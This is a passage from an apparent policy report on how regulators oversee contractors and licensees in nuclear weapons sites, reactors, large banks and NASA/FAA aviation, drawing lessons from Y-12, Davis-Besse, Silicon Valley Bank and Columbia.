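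Federal officials at Y-12 received a daily list of broken equipment. They told investigators that, under the assurance system, they could no longer intervene if the contractor had identified a fault and arranged a substitute. One said they had been instructed not to report on "how" contractors did their work. The federal site office sent headquarters favourable quarterly reports based on the contractors' self-assessments, and NNSA used those reports to give the contractors high ratings. As with the steel certificates at Bradken, several layers of approval relied on one source, although officials at Y-12 also had contrary evidence in the daily equipment lists.

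After the break-in, NNSA put the guards under the operating contractor and ordered that company to explain why it should keep its contract. The first guard at the scene lost his job. POGO called him a scapegoat and said he had done his job by apprehending the protesters, but the Inspector General reported that he did not draw his weapon and let the protesters take things out of their backpacks. He was not responsible, however, for a camera that had been broken for six months.

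That August, a DOE inspector found a copy of a security test in the patrol vehicle of a WSI official who was escorting him. Guards were due to take the test the next day. Investigators from the DOE Office of Inspector General later looked into the leak. Officials had emailed the questions to contractor staff for comment without detailed instructions to keep them secret. Security Magazine reported that the investigators partly blamed NNSA's "eyes on, hands off" approach to contractors.

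### Complaints about too much checking

In 2013, Congress set up a panel to examine how the government managed its nuclear weapons work. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, chaired it. In April 2014, they told senators in their *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* that the viability of the American deterrent was not in question. But that November, the panel concluded that the way the government ran this work was "inefficient and ineffective". The National Academies' *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2017) started from that finding.

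The panel particularly objected to what it called transactional oversight, in which officials check a contractor's individual decisions and paperwork instead of its overall results. For example, a field office might insist on approving each minor purchase while paying little attention to whether the plant's alarms worked. The panel also thought too many officials could obstruct a decision without being accountable for the outcome. It favoured fixed fees over fees that depended on annual grades, because contractors and officials spent so much effort on the grading.

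Mies (2016) later told a House committee that the deeper problem was political and military leaders' loss of interest in nuclear weapons since the Cold War. If he was right, reforming inspections would solve only part of the problem.

A separate commission reported in October 2015 on all 17 of DOE's national laboratories, three of which belong to NNSA. It counted more than 50 earlier reviews of the laboratories over four decades and made 36 recommendations. It found that several bodies often audited the same matters, and that DOE and the laboratories had lost trust in each other. One of its main proposals was for DOE to decide what work the laboratories did and let them decide how to do it.

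Letting contractors choose their methods suits research, where the laboratory usually knows more than the department about how to run an experiment. It works less well for safety and security, because a dangerous method can produce good results for years before an accident. The officials at Y-12 had been told to leave the "how" to the contractor, and the contractor left broken cameras unrepaired.

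Neither inquiry measured whether lighter oversight would let more faults through. Both relied heavily on interviews and site visits, and people who host audits have good reason to remember the useless ones. But redundant inspections can also harm safety, because preparing for a third audit of the same records takes up time that engineers could use to fix faults.

### Checking the contractor's monitoring

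NNSA and DOE continued to use contractor assurance systems after the Y-12 break-in. DOE requires a contractor to assess its own work, record and rank the problems it finds, correct them, track measures of its performance, tell the government promptly what it has learned, and test whether the system works. Federal officials can then inspect less where the system is strong and more where it is weak, but they must always do some of their own checks at nuclear facilities.

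The military made much the same bargain with weapons manufacturers through MIL-Q-9858, and the Y-12 officials' account suggests how it can fail. The contractor had listed its broken equipment, as required. But neither the contractor nor the government had assessed the combined effect of the faults, and the officials believed they had no right to demand repairs.

In 2015, three years after the break-in, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* reported that the agency still had no full policy on using information from these systems. Headquarters had given field offices little guidance on how to judge whether a contractor's information was reliable.

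GAO's August 2026 report, *DOE Contracting*, examined three sites where contractors are cleaning up nuclear waste. These sites are not weapons plants and can't represent the whole complex, but they operate under the same DOE order as the weapons plants. Field offices at Hanford and Idaho had declared their contractors' systems effective, although DOE had never defined "effective".

At Hanford, the contractor reviewed 33 of its more serious problems and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them. At Idaho, the contractor recorded 15 events in eight months that put workers at risk of too much radiation. An Idaho official told GAO that this could show the system was working, because it had exposed a trend, or failing, because nobody spotted the trend until there had been 15 events.

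The third site, Los Alamos, had not declared its contractor's system effective. A review there found that staff were reluctant to report problems and that managers pressed them to rank problems as minor. In 2023, the contractor discovered that people handling nuclear material were not properly qualified, and the resulting stop-work order delayed waste disposal and clean-up by 90 days.

DOE's own assessors had found similar weaknesses in 2024. In a sample of about 4,000 problems at nine sites, contractors had handled a quarter of them inadequately. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of breaches and deficiencies as optional improvements and then fixed them late or not at all.

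Few of these problems reach headquarters. The Hanford contractor recorded 2,734 problems in fiscal year 2024, while the field office tracked 346 for that contractor. Headquarters tracked only 64 across the entire clean-up programme in 2024 and 2025, none of them at Idaho. Senior officials should not track every minor problem, but they could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the 64. They had not carried out their planned assessments of field offices since 2020.

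The Hanford contractor's count fell to 1,908 the following year, but finding out whether that was an improvement requires inspecting the work.

DOE has fewer people to do that than it used to. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) found that 45 per cent of federal posts in the clean-up programme were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2025, compared with 17 per cent in its 2024 report. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary, 2026) reported that federal staff at Hanford fell from 305 to 209 in a year. NNSA's federal workforce also shrank, from 1,991 in late 2024 to 1,755 in early 2026 (Defense Daily, 2026). All four facility-oversight jobs at DOE's waste repository in Carlsbad, New Mexico, were vacant, though a DOE spokesperson told NOTUS, a news site, that the clean-up office still had the expertise it needed.

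An assurance system can reduce the number of federal inspectors a site needs, but the remaining inspectors have a harder job. They must judge whether a contractor's self-criticism is honest, which takes more experience than noticing a broken camera. At Hanford, an employee can still count as a new hire after two to five years.

### A board that can advise but not order

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to give an outside view of safety at DOE's weapons sites, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mostly does not regulate. According to GAO, the board is the only federal body that independently oversees safety at about 100 defence nuclear facilities on ten sites. It can investigate, publish its findings and make formal recommendations, to which the energy secretary must respond publicly, but it cannot fine a contractor, stop an operation or compel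 the secretary to accept its advice.

The board has resident inspectors at five of the ten sites. In 2018, eight of its roughly 100 staff were resident inspectors, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, a trade newsletter. The inspectors' pay and careers do not depend on the contractor or DOE, so they have less reason than either to protect a production schedule.

The board has sometimes changed what DOE does. In 2009, it drew attention to DOE's own estimate that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose the public to more than 100 times the guideline dose of radiation. DOE accepted the board's recommendation, removed flammable material and strengthened the building. In 2011, after an engineer at a Hanford waste plant said he had lost his post for raising safety concerns, the board found that the project's managers discouraged technical dissent.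 DOE accepted the board's recommendation in that case too, and later halted work on parts of the plant while engineers dealt with technical problems. DOE might have done some of this anyway, but in both cases the board had made the problem public and the secretary had to respond.

The board's staff can also continue working when DOE's cannot. During the funding lapse in fiscal year 2026, NNSA furloughed most of its federal workforce while contractors continued nuclear operations. The DNFSB (2026) told the energy secretary that it had overseen those operations throughout.

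DOE can also delay or decline to act. In 2024, the board warned that nobody had established whether faults running through an underground weapons laboratory in Nevada could move in an earthquake. Officials had known about the faults since at least 1989. DOE replied that NNSA was planning to investigate, but the board said in 2026 that it had seen no substantive action, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026).

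Because the board cannot give orders, it depends on access to information. In May 2018, DOE issued an order that put some facilities off limits to the board and required department staff to get instructions from headquarters before speaking to it (Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor). The following April, a board member said that DOE had twice in a row kept the board's staff out of meetings at one site (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*). Congress then strengthened the board's right of access, and DOE replaced the order in June 2020. GAO concluded that parts of the 2018 order had been inconsistent with the law even before Congress changed it.

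The dispute returned in 2026. On 10 March, two senior officials told field offices to send headquarters any request they thought might exceed the board's authority, and not to share draft safety standards. They argued that the board is only an adviser, that it has no authority over non-nuclear buildings or the safety of the weapons themselves, and that DOE must protect its internal deliberations.

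The DNFSB (2026) replied in April that the law entitles it to whatever access it "considers necessary", with narrow exceptions for individuals who lack a security clearance or a need to know. It also pointed out that the officials had cited the exclusion for weapon safety but left out the next sentence, which gives the board access to any weapons information it needs for its work.

DOE's officials are right that the board cannot direct operations, but the board has the stronger case on access. The officials are reasonably concerned that people may speak less freely in a meeting if an inspector is listening. Congress had already dealt with that concern by forbidding the board to publish deliberative information, a ban that would have been unnecessary if the board had no right to see it.

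The DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress that by July, DOE had explicitly refused eight of the board's requests in six months, and it called its difficulties the most significant in its history. NNSA had barred the board's staff from a regular safety call and blacked out parts of reports from Nevada. The board also lacked a quorum, which some DOE officials gave as a reason for not answering it.

One of the reviews the board could not finish concerned electrical testers at Pantex, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. The board had asked for 33 documents and held two meetings with staff from Pantex and a national laboratory. On 11 March, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the testers were within the board's jurisdiction.

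## Resident inspectors at reactors and banks

Most American power reactors and large banks are privately owned, but government inspectors work inside them year-round. Unlike the board that advises the Department of Energy, the agencies that employ these inspectors can order a company to change or stop what it is doing. Some of the worst failures in both industries still happened while inspectors were on the job.

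### Residents at nuclear power stations

In the 1970s, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) travelled from five regional offices to reactors and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). In a trial that began in June 1974, two inspectors moved close enough to the plants to cover four sites between them. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and assigned resident inspectors to 20 sites the next year.

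After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the NRC wanted resident inspectors at every plant, but the accident initially delayed their arrival. The NRC had planned to have 49 on site by the end of that September but had only 40, partly because it had sent staff to deal with the accident. By 1981, every operating plant had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

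The NRC now assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three, under *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual. In an ordinary week, a resident might read the control room's logbook, watch operators test a pump, walk through the plant looking for leaks, and check whether managers have fixed the faults their staff reported. Employees can also bring safety concerns to the resident.

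Federal rules give resident inspectors the same access as regular plant employees, subject to the same security and radiation precautions. The rules also forbid plant staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors must spend at least 50 hours a year at each site during nights, weekends and holidays, at times the plant can't predict. This minimum is less than 1 per cent of those hours.

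A power station employs hundreds of people, so two inspectors see very little of the work. Under the manual, they choose the activities that pose the greatest risk rather than a random sample. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous faults, but the results can't show how common faults are across the plant. The licensee remains responsible for safety and must correct every breach of the rules, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

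The NRC grades significant findings by colour. For a fault that could contribute to a meltdown, it estimates how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. A white, yellow or red finding generally brings extra inspections. The agency publishes its inspection reports, apart from most security details.

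Inspectors also see many faults too minor to grade. They report these to the plant but may not keep their own running record of them. The plant is supposed to spot any pattern, and inspectors review twice a year whether it has.

### Keeping residents objective

The NRC discourages resident inspectors from socialising with plant employees and sends them to inspect another site for at least a week each year. Their managers must assess their objectivity annually. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both "partiality and antagonism" towards the plant. Senior NRC managers who visit a site ask the licensee what it thinks of the agency's work there. This can expose an inspector who bullies people, but it also gives the plant a chance to complain about one who reports many problems.

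The main protection against capture is a limit on how long a resident can stay at one plant, and the NRC has relaxed it twice. The limit was five years in 1997, when the NRC (1997) warned that more residents were leaving each year and that it couldn't train replacements fast enough. The limit rose to seven years in 1998 and then to ten under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025), because posts were still hard to fill. Commissioner Hanson (2025) explained that making residents move at least every seven years made it harder to find and keep them.

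The NRC extended the limit on how long a resident can stay at one plant because of staff shortages. Longer stays help avoid vacancies and let residents get to know the plant better, but the shortages aren't evidence that inspectors stay independent for ten years. Even with a limit, residents can spend a whole career in the job by moving from plant to plant.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

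The Davis-Besse power station is on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. Its reactor vessel has a domed steel lid, or head, about 17 centimetres thick, with nozzles passing through it for the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction. If a nozzle cracks, water leaks out and evaporates, leaving acid that can corrode the steel.

According to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry considered in 1993 whether such a leak could badly damage a reactor head. It judged this unlikely because plants would notice the leak first, and the NRC agreed. The industry and its regulator therefore shared a mistaken assumption years before anyone had to interpret the evidence at Davis-Besse.

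That evidence built up during the late 1990s, as boric acid collected on the head and particles clogged the filters of air monitors, which staff had to change far more often than usual. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, a resident inspector saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the head. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that residents had known about both the deposits and the clogged filters. They did not realise that these could be signs of serious damage, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised their significance. The NRC also considered the operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected FirstEnergy less and asked fewer questions.

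In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

In March, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity about the size of a football next to it. The acid had eaten through the full thickness of the head, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the reactor's pressure. The lining wasn't designed for that, and if it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. GAO called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

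The NRC's Inspector General reported that December that staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks largely because they were concerned about the cost of a shutdown to FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. He also thought the agency had come to require near proof of danger before closing a plant, when it should have asked whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the report. An official in the Inspector General's office stood by it, but told ENR that the office had found that cost influenced the decision without judging how much influence it should have had. The official also said the office had not accused staff of sacrificing public safety.

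The NRC's task force blamed the industry and the agency for failing to learn from earlier leaks, and the plant for neglecting safety problems. It also found that the NRC had not put together information it already held about Davis-Besse. GAO added that the agency's estimate of the risk of delay was too low, but still above the level the NRC normally accepted. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft report did not give a balanced account of its actions.

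FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. In a settlement with federal prosecutors, it accepted that the government could prove employees had knowingly made false statements to keep the plant running past the end of 2001. It paid $28 million under that settlement and more than $5 million in a separate fine to the NRC, which said the fine was the largest in its history. Juries later convicted two former employees. The plant restarted in 2004, and the NRC continued extra inspections until 2009.

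### Fewer inspection hours in 2026

In March 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved the largest cut in reactor inspections since the current system began in 2000. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) put routine inspection of a typical site at about 2,165 hours a year in 2000 and 2,012 before the latest changes. The total now falls by 38 per cent, to about 1,250 hours. That reduction includes some changes made in 2025 and a separate reform of security inspections.

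The staff argued that plants had improved much faster than inspection had shrunk. Events that could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000. Emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. The average yearly number of findings worse than green had been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than before, although the NRC had relaxed some security thresholds.

These are better measures than the total number of findings, which depends heavily on the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2020, green findings that inspectors made themselves fell much more steeply than those revealed by harm to equipment or operations. The staff attributed part of the fall to changes in how inspectors interpreted the threshold for recording a fault, so they gave green findings less weight.

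But the plants improved while inspectors were spending about 2,000 hours a year at each site, so their record doesn't show how they would perform with 1,250. The staff acknowledged that they couldn't calculate how many hours a given level of performance requires. They also looked for procedures that produced few findings per hour. Few findings could mean that a procedure wastes time, or that it leads the plant to keep that part of its work in order.

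The cuts leave at least two resident inspectors at every site and reduce inspections by visiting specialists more than those by residents. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a team of engineering inspectors will come every three years instead of every year, and residents will train to cover some of the specialists' work. At Davis-Besse, however, the residents lacked the specialist knowledge to interpret what they saw. The commissioners said the agency could increase inspections again if safety performance fell significantly, but Davis-Besse was getting good ratings while its reactor head corroded.

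By 2028, plants will also take over leading the mock attacks that test their guards, while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Bunn had wanted people independent of the guards to design such exercises.

### Examiners inside banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks, keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks. Amodei cited this arrangement as the precedent for embedded evaluators. Many of these examiners have desks in the banks' offices. They question managers, read internal risk reports and can demand almost any record.

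Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who want their money back) and exposure to market movements. The bank learns its ratings but may not publish them. When examiners find a weakness, they usually issue a written warning that requires the bank to fix it. Their agencies can also fine the bank, restrict its growth or remove its managers, and the OCC can close a national bank. Formal enforcement orders are normally public, but warnings are not.

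In 2009, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what the bank should learn from the financial crisis. According to *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a ProPublica investigation reprinted by Common Dreams, Beim's report described a culture of groupthink in which managers sought consensus and softened findings through layers of review. Examiners were afraid to make a mistake or contradict their superiors.

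Several people told Beim that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference". One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark, but he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), another reprint of the ProPublica story.

CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reported that examiners also told Beim they found it demoralising when a bank complained about them and their managers didn't support them. Some blamed the deference on a lack of seniority and training. Others believed that a friendly manner made it easier to get information, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. Rotating examiners would not have solved any of these problems. The New York Fed would have had to back its examiners in disputes and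 make sure they could get information without the bank's goodwill.

In 2014, ProPublica published secret recordings made by Carmen Segarra, a lawyer. The New York Fed had hired her in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her seven months later. Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors had pressed her to change that finding.

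The recordings also covered a deal in which Goldman was helping the Spanish bank Santander meet its capital requirements. A senior Fed supervisor called it "legal but shady", but he and his colleagues questioned Goldman about it only gently. Afterwards, one of them suggested reassuring Goldman that their questions weren't criticism, so that it would keep telling them about such deals.

The New York Fed denied firing Segarra for her findings. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true. Segarra chose what to record, and a few meetings can't show how the Fed treated other banks. But she recorded actual conversations, and they match what examiners had told Beim two years before she arrived.

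The OCC planned to move many of its examiners out of banks' offices, partly to protect their independence. Bloomberg News reported that the plan was dropped under the first Trump administration.

### Thirty-one warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. The bank's examiners had known about many of its weaknesses, although it was not one of the giant banks that the Fed watches most closely.

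In a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also found that its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. They had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and when they found problems, they did not make sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. Late in 2021, examiners criticised the bank's plans for coping with a loss of deposits but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. They downgraded its management the following summer and began preparing an enforcement agreement, but had not finished it when the bank failed.

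The bank had 31 unresolved warnings by then, three times the average for similar banks, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*. The review partly blamed changes made in 2019, which exempted all but the largest banks from the strictest rules and encouraged less assertive supervision, as KQED reported. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, so his predecessors had made most of the decisions it criticised.

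A witness whose testimony the House Oversight Committee (2023) published thought examiners should have concentrated on the risks that could make the bank fail, rather than been tougher. He said they already had considerable powers but had drifted into something like management consulting. The 31 warnings fit both explanations. Examiners who issue so many may be too timid to enforce any of them, but a long list also lets a bank show progress by fixing its paperwork while it leaves a dangerous bet on interest rates in place.

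The Fed has since moved towards the witness's view. In late 2025, it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than on procedures and documentation. It also planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed similar limits on what examiners could warn banks about. A narrower focus might have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, where the greatest danger was financial. But it could also discourage examiners from warning a bank about weak controls before they lead to losses.

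### Whether closer supervision reduces risk

Comparing closely supervised banks with others can be misleading, because examiners spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the Fed's regional districts. A bank can rank among the largest in its district, while a bank of the same size ranks much lower in a district with bigger banks. Records of supervisors' time showed that top-ranked banks received more attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk.

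The top-ranked banks had less risky loans and less volatile results than similar banks that ranked lower, and they suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. According to a summary of the research, their shares were also less risky but had correspondingly lower returns. Shareholders may therefore have given up some return for the added safety.

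All three authors worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in showing that supervision works. Top-ranked banks may also differ from the others in ways the matching did not account for. The study measured how much supervisory attention banks received, not whether examiners worked on site. It is still better evidence than a list of failures, because it includes banks that never got into trouble.

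*How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the benefits of bank supervision appear when the industry is in trouble. In good years, supervision can look like an expense that achieves nothing. Something similar may be true of reactors, where the NRC is reducing inspections after a long period of good results.

### How the two systems compare

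| | Residents at reactors | Examiners at large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Up to ten years at one site | Lead examiners usually move after about five years |
| Publicity | Graded findings and most reports are public | Ratings and warnings are secret; formal orders are normally public |
| Powers | The resident reports problems; the agency can fine the plant or shut it | The examiner recommends action; the agencies can fine the bank, restrict it or remove managers |
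| Pay | Government salary; licensees' fees cover most of the agency's budget | Agency salary; banks' fees fund the OCC |

Regulators keep bank ratings secret because publishing a bad one could cause a run on the bank. Public knowledge of a white finding can't make a reactor fail, so the NRC can publish with much less risk. But because the 31 warnings to Silicon Valley Bank were also secret, depositors and shareholders could not press the bank to act on them, and nobody outside could ask the Fed why it was waiting.

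In both systems, the inspected firms help pay for inspection through fees, but they don't choose the inspector or set the inspector's salary. This avoids the worst problem in Gujarat, where each plant hired its own auditor. Unlike reactor operators, banks can sometimes switch regulators by changing their licence. This gives them a way to apply pressure, because the old regulator loses their fees. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched in 2007, leaving the OCC for an agency with a reputation for leniency.

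Banks can also offer examiners better-paid jobs. Senior examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they have supervised. The study of alternating state and federal examiners found no sign that hopes of a bank job made examiners lenient, but it did not cover resident teams at the largest banks.

### Not seeing, not acting and not being told

A resident inspector may fail to recognise a fault, recognise it but not get it fixed, or never receive the information that would reveal it, and each of these failures needs a different remedy.

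The residents at Davis-Besse saw the evidence but didn't understand it. With more hours on site they would probably have seen more rust, but they needed someone who knew what boric acid does to steel, or a routine way to pass odd observations to such a person. This is why visiting specialists are useful, even if they see each plant only briefly.

Examiners had written down many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems, but nobody was making the bank fix them, so a deadline with a consequence might have helped more than better detection. For example, a regulator could stop a bank from growing once a serious warning had gone unresolved for a year, unless a named senior official signed an exception. An official who wanted to wait would then have to take responsibility for the delay, whereas usually an examiner who wants action has to justify it. However, examiners might issue fewer serious warnings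 if they knew each one could trigger a penalty.

A company can hide problems from even a large resident team by withholding information. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders there lost more than $6 billion on complex bets on company debt. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had for a time stopped sending the OCC its investment bank's daily profit-and-loss figures. It had also left data about the office that made the losing trades out of some routine reports. The OCC had a legal right to all this information, but its examiners were slow to notice the gap in the reports.

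False information is harder to deal with than a refusal, because an inspector who receives an answer has no obvious reason to keep asking. When FirstEnergy told the NRC in 2001 that its earlier inspections had found no serious problem with the reactor head, the agency could have asked for the photographs, one of which the plant had shown to a resident inspector the year before.

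## Aircraft and spacecraft: inspection handed to the manufacturer

NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, both began to do less checking themselves and rely more on employees of the companies they oversaw. Both agencies' oversight was later examined in inquiries into fatal accidents. The inquiries criticised the lighter oversight each time, but did not always conclude that it had caused the accident.

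### Three stamps on a shuttle job

Government mandatory inspection points were steps in preparing a Space Shuttle that required a check by a NASA inspector. United Space Alliance, a company owned by Boeing and Lockheed Martin, did most of the work at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Its technicians stamped the paperwork with a T when they finished a task, such as connecting a cable. For some tasks, a company quality inspector then checked the work and added a Q. At a mandatory inspection point, a NASA inspector also checked it and added an N.

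Preparing one shuttle for flight involved about 730,000 tasks that needed a T, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003), an appendix to its report. About 140,000 of them also needed a Q, and only about 8,500 needed an N.

| | NASA inspections | Contractor inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1989 | 44,000 | 300,000 |
| Kennedy, 2003 | 8,500 | 140,000 |
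| Marshall, 1990 | 49,000 | 821,000 |
| Marshall, 2002 | 13,700 | 461,000 |

The contractors roughly halved their own inspections over the same period, so they did not make up for the checks NASA had dropped. The appendix gives the later Kennedy figures for a single preparation for flight but does not state what the 1989 figures cover, so the exact size of NASA's cut is uncertain. The Board's main report puts it at more than 80 per cent.

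NASA's engineers decided which inspections to keep by reviewing tasks where a failure could destroy the shuttle or end its mission, and work that nobody could see later. This was a reasonable way to rank dangers, but it took little account of how often each kind of job went wrong, and Kennedy Space Center rarely changed the list afterwards.

Marshall turned the mandatory inspection points it dropped into optional ones. At Thiokol, which made the booster motors, staff telephoned NASA's quality office 15 minutes before work reached one of these points. They then went ahead whether or not an inspector had arrived, so NASA could still look at the work but could no longer delay it.

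### The case for fewer inspectors

NASA's *Report of the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team* (1995) argued for lighter oversight. Christopher Kraft, a former director of Johnson Space Center, led the team, and several of its members had been executives at shuttle contractors.

The team thought NASA was still treating the shuttle as an experiment after more than 65 successful launches. Between flights, workers replaced about 150 equipment packages on each orbiter, although an average mission had only ten faults, most of them trivial. Repeated ground tests were also using up the parts' service life.

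Since the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA's safety and quality effort had grown to perhaps 4,000 people, at a cost of more than $350 million. Kraft's team called this effort "duplicative and expensive". The team said that managers and engineers avoided decisions involving risk because they feared the personal consequences, and that people could hide behind a "safety shield" to block useful changes. It said the system might even make the shuttle less safe, because it weakened individual responsibility.

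The team wanted NASA to withdraw from daily operations and put a single prime contractor in charge. No existing contractor felt responsible for the whole shuttle, so none had a reason to reduce the total cost. The team also considered a government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, like those at the Army's ammunition plants, but thought it would take too long to set up. In 1996, NASA gave United Space Alliance a contract to run most shuttle operations.

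Kraft's point about responsibility is a version of the argument that people slacken when they share responsibility, although in most experiments pairs still caught more faults than one person did. His argument from experience was weaker, because by early 1995 NASA had lost one shuttle in 67 flights, or about 1.5 per cent, and no airline would call an aircraft with that loss rate mature. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on the 113th flight.

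Inspections also caused delays. NASA's quality managers told the Columbia investigators that more staff could have spared workers from waiting for an inspector at busy times. So some of the delay came from having too few inspectors, and cutting their numbers would not have fixed it. Some inspectors also treated the contractor as an adversary, which may have discouraged its staff from disclosing problems.

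### What the Columbia inquiry found

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said in *A Look Ahead* (2003), the final part of its main report, that the weaknesses in quality inspection were unrelated to the accident but could contribute to another one.

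Nearly everyone the Board interviewed at Kennedy thought the inspections were inadequate and hard to expand. For two years, inspectors had been asking for a final check of the main engines before workers moved them for installation. Managers refused because they lacked staff, so the inspectors did the check informally. The Board also found that the official list required some pointless inspections and left out critical ones, so restoring the old number of inspections would not have put them where they were needed.

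Between October 2000 and March 2003, NASA's inspectors at Kennedy formally rejected the contractor's work 20 times in 141,127 inspections, or 0.014 per cent. The Board considered this rate statistically improbable. Managers had discouraged inspectors from rejecting work and told them to help the contractor fix it instead. An inspector who found a loose fitting typically declined to stamp the job and came back once a technician had tightened it. Nobody recorded the fault, so NASA could not tell which jobs went wrong most often.

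Some witnesses said people had taken work refused by one inspector to another to get it accepted. The same thing had happened at Lockland, and it undermines the protection against bad work that a second approval is meant to give. Staff also found parts stamped "ground test only" on shuttles, in some cases after flight.

Brigadier General Duane Deal, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, went further in a personal supplement published in the Board's *Report Volume II* (2003). He wrote that Kennedy's quality manager had threatened inspectors for making unscheduled checks, and that contractor technicians sometimes had to train the inspectors who would judge their work. Deal thought the Board had been too mild in presenting such problems as observations, which NASA could ignore more easily than formal recommendations.

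The Board viewed the contractor's workplace safety programme more favourably, as it let any employee halt a job by calling a "time out". But when NASA's inspectors sampled the company's work and reported a problem to it, the contract did not require the company to reply or fix the problem.

NASA had also lost track of some inspections it had delegated to another part of the government. In 1996, it asked the military's contract inspectors to perform mandatory inspections of bolt catchers, which trap pieces of the bolts that release the boosters. The NASA Office of Inspector General later found that the inspectors had not performed them, although the letter of delegation would have led readers to assume that a government inspector was checking the parts.

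John Logsdon, another Board member, blamed NASA for wrongly describing the shuttle as a mature system. He told the journalist Graham Warwick that handing operations to a contractor and reducing safety oversight was "a mistake". The Board's main remedy was to take technical decisions away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, as the Navy had done with SUBSAFE. It also suggested an independent review of every inspection requirement, and NASA (2004) included the mandatory inspection points in its plan to return the shuttle to flight.

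### How the FAA delegates

The FAA must approve the design of each type of airliner, the factory's production system and every finished aircraft. It has used private engineers to help with this work for decades. Under its older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a manufacturer, who dealt directly with FAA specialists.

Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which Boeing adopted in 2009, the FAA authorises a unit within the company instead. The FAA approves the unit's procedures manual and decides which kinds of findings the unit may make. The company chooses the unit's members, who remain its employees.

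For a new aircraft, the manufacturer submits certification plans that set out how it will show that each system meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate. If it delegates the plan for a cargo door, Boeing's designers produce the drawings and test results, and a member of the unit, also on Boeing's payroll, decides whether they show that the door meets the rules and signs on the FAA's behalf. FAA staff supervise the unit mainly by auditing samples of its work and may never examine that door.

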